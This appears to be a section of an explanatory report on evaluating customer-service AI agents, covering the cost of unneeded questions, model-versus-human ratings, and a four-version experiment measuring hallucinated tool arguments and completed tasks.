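Unneeded questions waste a customer's time, and too many may make the customer leave. Zhou and colleagues sensibly measured this burden by having participants rate the number of questions and the effort of answering. But all the participants talked to the same agent, and the researchers didn't vary how much it asked, so the study can't show at what point questions start to drive people away. One Genie user stayed to the end despite seven confirmations, but a single participant is very little evidence.

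Model ratings are a poor substitute for human ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's, on a scale with at most five steps.

The courier could measure this by recording the question at which each customer leaves. If, for illustration, 2% of customers leave at each question, one unneeded question in every conversation would lose about 20 bookings in 1,000. The courier could compare that with the number of vans it sends at the wrong time. The real percentage probably depends on whether the question seems reasonable. Customers are likely to accept being asked once for the number of parcels, but much less likely to accept being asked again after they have answered.

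### Comparing four versions of one agent

To find out what the record and the questions each contribute, a developer can test four versions of the same agent.

| Version | Record and controller | Told to ask | If the time window is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form calling | No | No | The model can call the tool with any value |
| Record alone | Yes | No | The controller holds the call and saves a draft |
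| Questions alone | No | Yes | The model should ask, but can still call the tool |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The controller holds the call and has the model ask |

In any version, the model may ask a question without being told to, and the test should count it.

1. Collect 100 real requests and write three versions of each. One is complete, one lacks a value that the agent can look up, and one lacks a value that only the customer knows. The lookup version is there to catch unneeded questions that an ordinary pair would miss.
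2. Use the same model, tools, harness and turn limit throughout. Moving Kimi K2.5 to a different harness raised its paired score on AgentAbstain by almost 12 points, which could easily hide the effect of a record.
3. Run everything three times. For GPT-5.5, 16.2% of the AgentAbstain tasks that called for restraint didn't have the same result in all three runs.
4. Give the simulated customer a fixed set of facts and have it reveal only what the agent asks about. Some customers should reply vaguely, refuse, or change their minds.
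5. Trace every value in every call. Code can find exact matches in the customer's messages, the lookups and the declared defaults. A person then checks the values without a match and a sample of those with one, without knowing which version of the agent produced them.
6. Repeat a smaller set of tasks with real people, and check that the four versions still come out in the same order.

This makes 3,600 runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed about 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, reading every run would take about 650 hours, so code should do the first pass.

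The main results to compare are hallucinated arguments per gap and completed tasks. The record-alone version will complete few of the tasks where only the customer knows the value, because it often can't get it, but it's still worth including. If it produces many hallucinated arguments, the model is inventing values as it fills in the record, and the developer should check the escape values and the evidence field first. If the version with both the record and questions does no better than questions alone, the record isn't preventing any additional inventions, though it may still be useful for corrections and confirmations.

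A hundred requests are enough to detect only a large effect. Suppose adding the record fixes 15 of the 100 incomplete requests and breaks 5 that worked before. The net gain is 10 points, with a 95% margin of about ±8.5 points. With 400 requests and the same proportions, the margin is about ±4 points. Repeated runs of one request make its result more reliable, but they don't count as extra requests. If the best version has no hallucinated arguments in 100 independent calls, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
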